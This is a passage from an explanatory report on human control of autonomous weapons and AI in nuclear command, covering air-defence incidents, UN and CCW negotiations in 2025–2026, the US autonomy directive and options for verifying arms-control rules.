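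The legal and moral arguments for human control are strong when swarms are aimed at people, because the target may be a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender. Human approval is useful only if the operator can see the target and has time to look, which limits how many attacks one operator can handle. Jamming and competition with rivals are more serious objections to human control of swarms than of nuclear launch, but they don't show that software can recognise surrender. Although tanks have crews too, an army could reasonably accept much more autonomy against tanks and radars than against infantry.

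Requiring a person to approve each shot would often defeat the purpose of weapons that defend against missiles and drones. The ICRC (2016) lists the constraints that seem to keep these weapons under control: they perform a single task, mainly attack objects rather than people, work in a limited area for a limited time, and have procedures for a person to deactivate them. These constraints provide several parts of meaningful control without requiring a person to decide on each missile.

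The main danger is that the defence shoots down a crewed aircraft, and people have contributed to such mistakes both by rejecting a system's correct identification and by accepting a wrong one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air defence incidents as one of its three case studies of excessive reliance on machines. According to the paper, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under stress and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people aboard. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

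Militaries could let defences fire automatically at small drones and missiles but require a person to approve firing at anything that might have a crew. Such a rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery had classified it as a missile. The battery's operators would have needed a second source of information, such as a shared picture of friendly flights, and enough time to consult it.

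## Rules, pledges and negotiations

No treaty requires a person to order a nuclear launch or to choose the target of a conventional weapon. Several governments have made pledges about nuclear launch, but nobody can enforce them. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years on an instrument that may or may not become law.

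### Pledges on nuclear launch

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. It is not legally binding.

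No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives most of their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear states run their command systems.

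The Western objection is weak because the resolution doesn't forbid AI in NC3. Its demand for "control and oversight" explicitly covers systems that already include AI, so its sponsors expected that some would. A better objection would be that the phrase is vague when applied to all of NC3, because some NC3 systems, such as a satellite that detects heat, work without a person deciding anything.

Britain, France and the United States had already made pledges almost as broad as the resolution they rejected:

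| Pledge | What people keep control of | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| Britain and France, from 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out their own decisions | Which actions are critical |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and planning before the decision, and the weapon's behaviour after it |
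| India, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | What counts as control or oversight |

If software interpreted sensor data as an attack and showed the president a single recommended response, his approval would satisfy the American and Chinese statement, because a person would have made the decision. The same process would probably breach the American pledge of 2022 unless somebody had also checked the warning. The officers who exposed the false alarm of 1979 were informing a decision that others would make, so only the broader pledges would keep people like them in the system.

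Two former American officials who worked on these pledges discuss them in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, wouldn't call the 2024 statement an agreement. After President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met, both governments put the same sentence into their accounts of the meeting. It was still an achievement, because China rarely says anything about nuclear policy. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, says people often misread the American position as "no AI in NC3". He thinks AI belongs throughout NC3, especially in early warning, as long as the president makes the first decision to use a nuclear weapon.

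Vaddi also raises a harder case, in which a president approves one attack plan and autonomous weapons already in the region carry it out without further approval for each target. He says the United States has no nuclear delivery systems of this kind, but a government could build them without breaking the 2024 statement. The statement also does not cover Poseidon in the days after its release. McGuire would for now accept a "bright line" against fully autonomous nuclear delivery, because such weapons might add little to what missiles and crewed forces can do.

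India moved closer to the other pledges in 2026. On 19 October its delegate, Manish Tewari, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as News India Times (2026) reports. This is consistent with India's abstention a year earlier, because the principle covers only the decision, while the resolution covers the systems around it. Tewari also said that India was ready to make its no-first-use policy a multilateral legal commitment. This would be hard to combine with automated launch on warning, because a state whose computer launched on a false alarm would have used nuclear weapons first.

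Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. News India Times describes mounting anxiety about this in the October debate but does not mention a successor resolution. The next call for human control of nuclear weapons came from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has any. They addressed it to the nuclear-armed states at the end of their first review conference, on 4 December 2026. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Five of them belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes.

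Russia has made none of these pledges.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Diplomats could later put these elements into a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The group's Dutch chair revised the draft elements session by session, and the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

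The report characterizes autonomous weapons, and the group had already accepted in 2023 that complying with the law of war requires control over them. Because negotiators agree on these points, they now have a common understanding of what they are negotiating about, which they lacked for most of the previous decade.

In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the elements in the draft and listed others that a binding instrument would need. One is a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Another would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks or radars. A weapon limited to these would not have to detect whether a civilian building, such as a hotel, had just become a military objective because troops had moved in. In November, the ICRC was still asking for the ban on targeting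 people.

Treaty supporters disagree about the report's value. Human Rights Watch thinks it leaves out some of the progress made in the group but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a legal advocacy group, considers it heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Support for negotiating on the basis of the elements grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. That was a majority of the convention's 128 members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block negotiations.

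### The November conference

The members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

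*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan's wording weakened. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the plan in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and had suggested "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone.

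Under the final mandate, a group of experts must "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. She has a point, since the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument. "Elaborating" a text may also involve much the same work as "negotiating" one. The more serious loss is that the mandate doesn't commit the experts to prohibiting anything. Making the result binding will also take another consensus decision, so a government that opposes a binding instrument can help draft the text for two years and then refuse to make it binding.

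Russia resisted negotiations most openly. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient.

The United States also opposed binding rules. In December 2025 it voted with Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea against a General Assembly resolution that anticipated negotiations on autonomous weapons. The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6. McGuire says the United States opposes a ban because renouncing fully autonomous weapons is probably not militarily viable. The Trump administration is also suspicious of international rules on AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the administration voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which the United States had supported a year earlier, because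 the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology.

China's position is less clear. It abstained on the December 2025 resolution, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, as opponents of the November proposal. In 2022 China proposed to the expert group a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features included being impossible to stop once active and being able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little.

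Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites the Guardian. Ukraine relies on increasingly autonomous drones to hold its front line, but backing negotiations would not commit it to the result, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Ukraine could support negotiations now and decide whether to join after the war.

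In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, for a resolution that the ICRC describes as calling for negotiations on an instrument. In November, more than 100 states wanted a treaty. Løvold concludes that those states will have to seek one outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the convention have gone outside it before, to negotiate bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

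Both treaties have well over 100 members, and the mine ban led many countries to destroy their stocks. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set stricter rules than Russia would accept, but it would not cover Russia, and the members nearest to Russia might be the first to leave.

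### The American directive and the dispute with Anthropic

Without a treaty, national policy sets most of the limits. The main American document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though people often think it does. For a ship's missile defences, an officer's decision to switch the system on might be enough, while a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town might need much closer supervision.

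The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get instructions from an operator. Weapons that defend bases and vehicles under human supervision are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the need is urgent.

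These rules address several parts of real control, including understanding of the weapon and limits on area and time. They would be fairly easy to weaken, because the directive is internal policy and the Pentagon can change it without approval from Congress or allies. The update the president ordered in June 2026 may already have replaced the 2023 wording. The main risk is a longer list of exemptions, which could mean that far fewer weapons go through review even if the phrase about human judgment stays the same.

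Companies can impose limits of their own. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, disagreed over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's technology, including in fully autonomous weapons. McGuire points out that Anthropic argued the technology wasn't ready for such weapons yet, rather than objecting to them on principle. That position is much weaker than the ICRC's, because good enough test results would overcome Anthropic's objection, whereas the ICRC would ban autonomous attacks on people whatever the tests found. A supplier's conditions also last only as long as the contract, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier.

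### Weapons between the treaties

Each treaty on arms or military conduct covers a particular type of weapon or situation, so a new combination can fall outside all of them.

| Weapon or practice | Nearest rules | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed drone, such as Poseidon | Non-Proliferation Treaty; CCW talks | The treaty lets five states choose how to deliver their warheads; the talks concern conventional weapons |
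| Automated launch of nuclear missiles | Resolution 80/23; leaders' pledges | None is binding |
| Autonomous swarm that attacks soldiers with explosives | Law of war | It limits each attack, but no treaty bans the weapon |
| AI that recommends targets for an officer to approve | Law of war | A person approves the attack, so the weapon isn't autonomous, however hasty the approval |
| Police drone that decides by itself whom to tear-gas | Chemical Weapons Convention; CCW | The first allows tear gas for policing; the second doesn't apply to riots |
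| Uncrewed boats and aircraft that meet at sea | US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Its definitions assume a crew |

Even a successful negotiation in Geneva could leave the gap for nuclear-armed drones open. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems included a phrase in square brackets that limited its characterization of these weapons to the scope of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. If a future protocol has the same limit, an autonomous drone carrying a nuclear warhead would fall outside it. Most nuclear pledges cover only the decision to launch, so they wouldn't fill the gap either.

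The law of war applies to every weapon, including those that no specific treaty covers and those that didn't exist when states wrote it. It forbids using a swarm to attack civilians, and any Poseidon attack on a city would be very hard to justify under the rule on proportionality. Human rights law covers police drones. But these rules are used to judge particular attacks, usually after they have happened. They don't stop a government from building a weapon or sending it to sea, and the main dangers of Poseidon and automated launch arise before anyone has attacked.

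The gap at sea would be the easiest to close. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after a series of collisions and near misses. It requires their warships to keep clear of each other and avoid mock attacks, and it provided for yearly meetings between the two navies to review incidents. The agreement defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, and it covers only "manned" aircraft. An amendment of a few lines could extend it to armed drones.

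### What outsiders could verify

Arms control agreements often depend on inspection, but how much inspection they need depends on what a cheat would gain. A rule that hardly anyone wants to break can survive with little. The proposals for limiting these weapons differ widely on both counts:

| Proposal | What outsiders could check | What they couldn't check | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
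| Ban on automated nuclear launch | Published procedures, and the staffing of launch posts | Whether hidden software can bypass the staff | Small for most states |
| Limits on uncrewed nuclear delivery | Submarines and other large launchers; whether a vehicle holds a warhead | What the vehicle would do after launch | Small while a state's missiles can still get through |
| Ban on swarms that target people | Wreckage, and records of past attacks | The software in use during the next attack | Large in an infantry war |
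| Incident hotlines | Whether the other side answers | Whether its explanation is true | Small |

**Automated launch.** A government could invite foreign officers to watch its missile crews run a launch drill. The officers would see that people can launch the missiles, but they couldn't rule out an automatic launch system. Someone could also install one after they left.

The ban might hold anyway. A state that automates in secret can't use the system to coerce rivals who don't know about it, and the state still risks a misfire. It can be somewhat surer of retaliating if attacked, but states with submarines at sea already have most of that assurance. A small nuclear power that feared losing its leaders and its launchers on the same day would have the strongest reason to cheat.

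The wording of a ban would matter as much as the inspection. Russia's Perimeter system leaves the last step to a duty officer, so Russia could sign a ban on launch "without human action" and keep the system as it is. A stricter text could require an order from a national leader or a successor named in advance. That would rule out launch by an officer whose authority is triggered by sensors, but it might also rule out some of the delegation to human commanders that governments have relied on as an alternative to automation.

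**Uncrewed nuclear delivery.** Inspectors already have experience checking for nuclear warheads. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. In a 1989 experiment, the Soviet government let American scientists aboard the cruiser Slava, where they detected a nuclear warhead inside a cruise missile launcher. Inspectors could use the same methods to check that a drone in a hangar had no nuclear warhead, but they could not test every drone in an army that uses thousands. A workable rule would therefore cover only types above a certain size and range.

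Poseidon suits this approach well, because Russia would find it very hard to secretly build the submarines that carry it. Inspectors couldn't tell from outside whether the vehicle chooses its own target, which makes McGuire's bright line against autonomous nuclear delivery hard to verify. A limit on the number of vehicles wouldn't require them to know this, and Russia would give up little by accepting it. The obstacle is political, because Russia would want limits on American missile defences in return, and the two countries are not known to be negotiating.

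**Swarms that target people.** Sampling drones is easy in principle. Suppose an army has 10,000 of them and has put forbidden software on 5 percent. An inspector who tests 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

An army would have to let a foreign inspector read its drones' targeting code, which would help an enemy deceive them. The inspection result would also be valid only until the next software update, which the army could send to every drone overnight.

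Checking attacks afterwards is more promising. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested using sealed records of human decisions. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. When an operator approves an attack, the system saves the images he saw and the command he gave.
2. Software calculates a short code from that record. Any later change to the record would produce a different code.
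3. The army sends the code to an international body but keeps the record secret.
4. If investigators question the attack, the army hands over the record, and the body checks that it still produces the same code.

Such a record would prove that a person approved the attack, and its time stamps would show whether the same person approved thirty others in the same minute. It wouldn't help if the army sent no code and denied owning the drone. Investigators would then need to trace the wreck, as they did with the tear gas grenades in Ukraine. The chemical in those grenades was itself evidence of a breach, whereas an explosive drone leaves the same crater whether or not a person chose the target.

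States would gain most from cheating on a ban on swarms that hunt infantry without human control, because an army short of soldiers and facing heavy jamming could use them to win ground. Compliance would therefore depend mainly on each side's fear of retaliation in kind, soldiers' and officers' reluctance to risk prosecution, and the wish to keep allies. Those pressures have restrained the use of lethal gas in most wars, but they have not stopped the use of tear gas in Ukraine, and an autonomous swarm would be worth more to a commander than tear gas.

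**Hotlines** need almost no verification, because each side can test them by calling, but they are useful only when both governments want to talk. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart and the two agreed on a ceasefire. But in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

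In the hypothetical clash between Arland's and Boria's boats, a hotline could have helped at 14:20, when both leaders learned of the deaths. Arland could have used it to send its boat's steering data at once, though Boria would have had to decide whether the data was genuine. But the clash itself was over in under two minutes, too quickly for a hotline to stop it. The two navies would have gained more from agreeing beforehand to keep armed uncrewed boats several kilometres apart, which either side could have checked with an ordinary radar.
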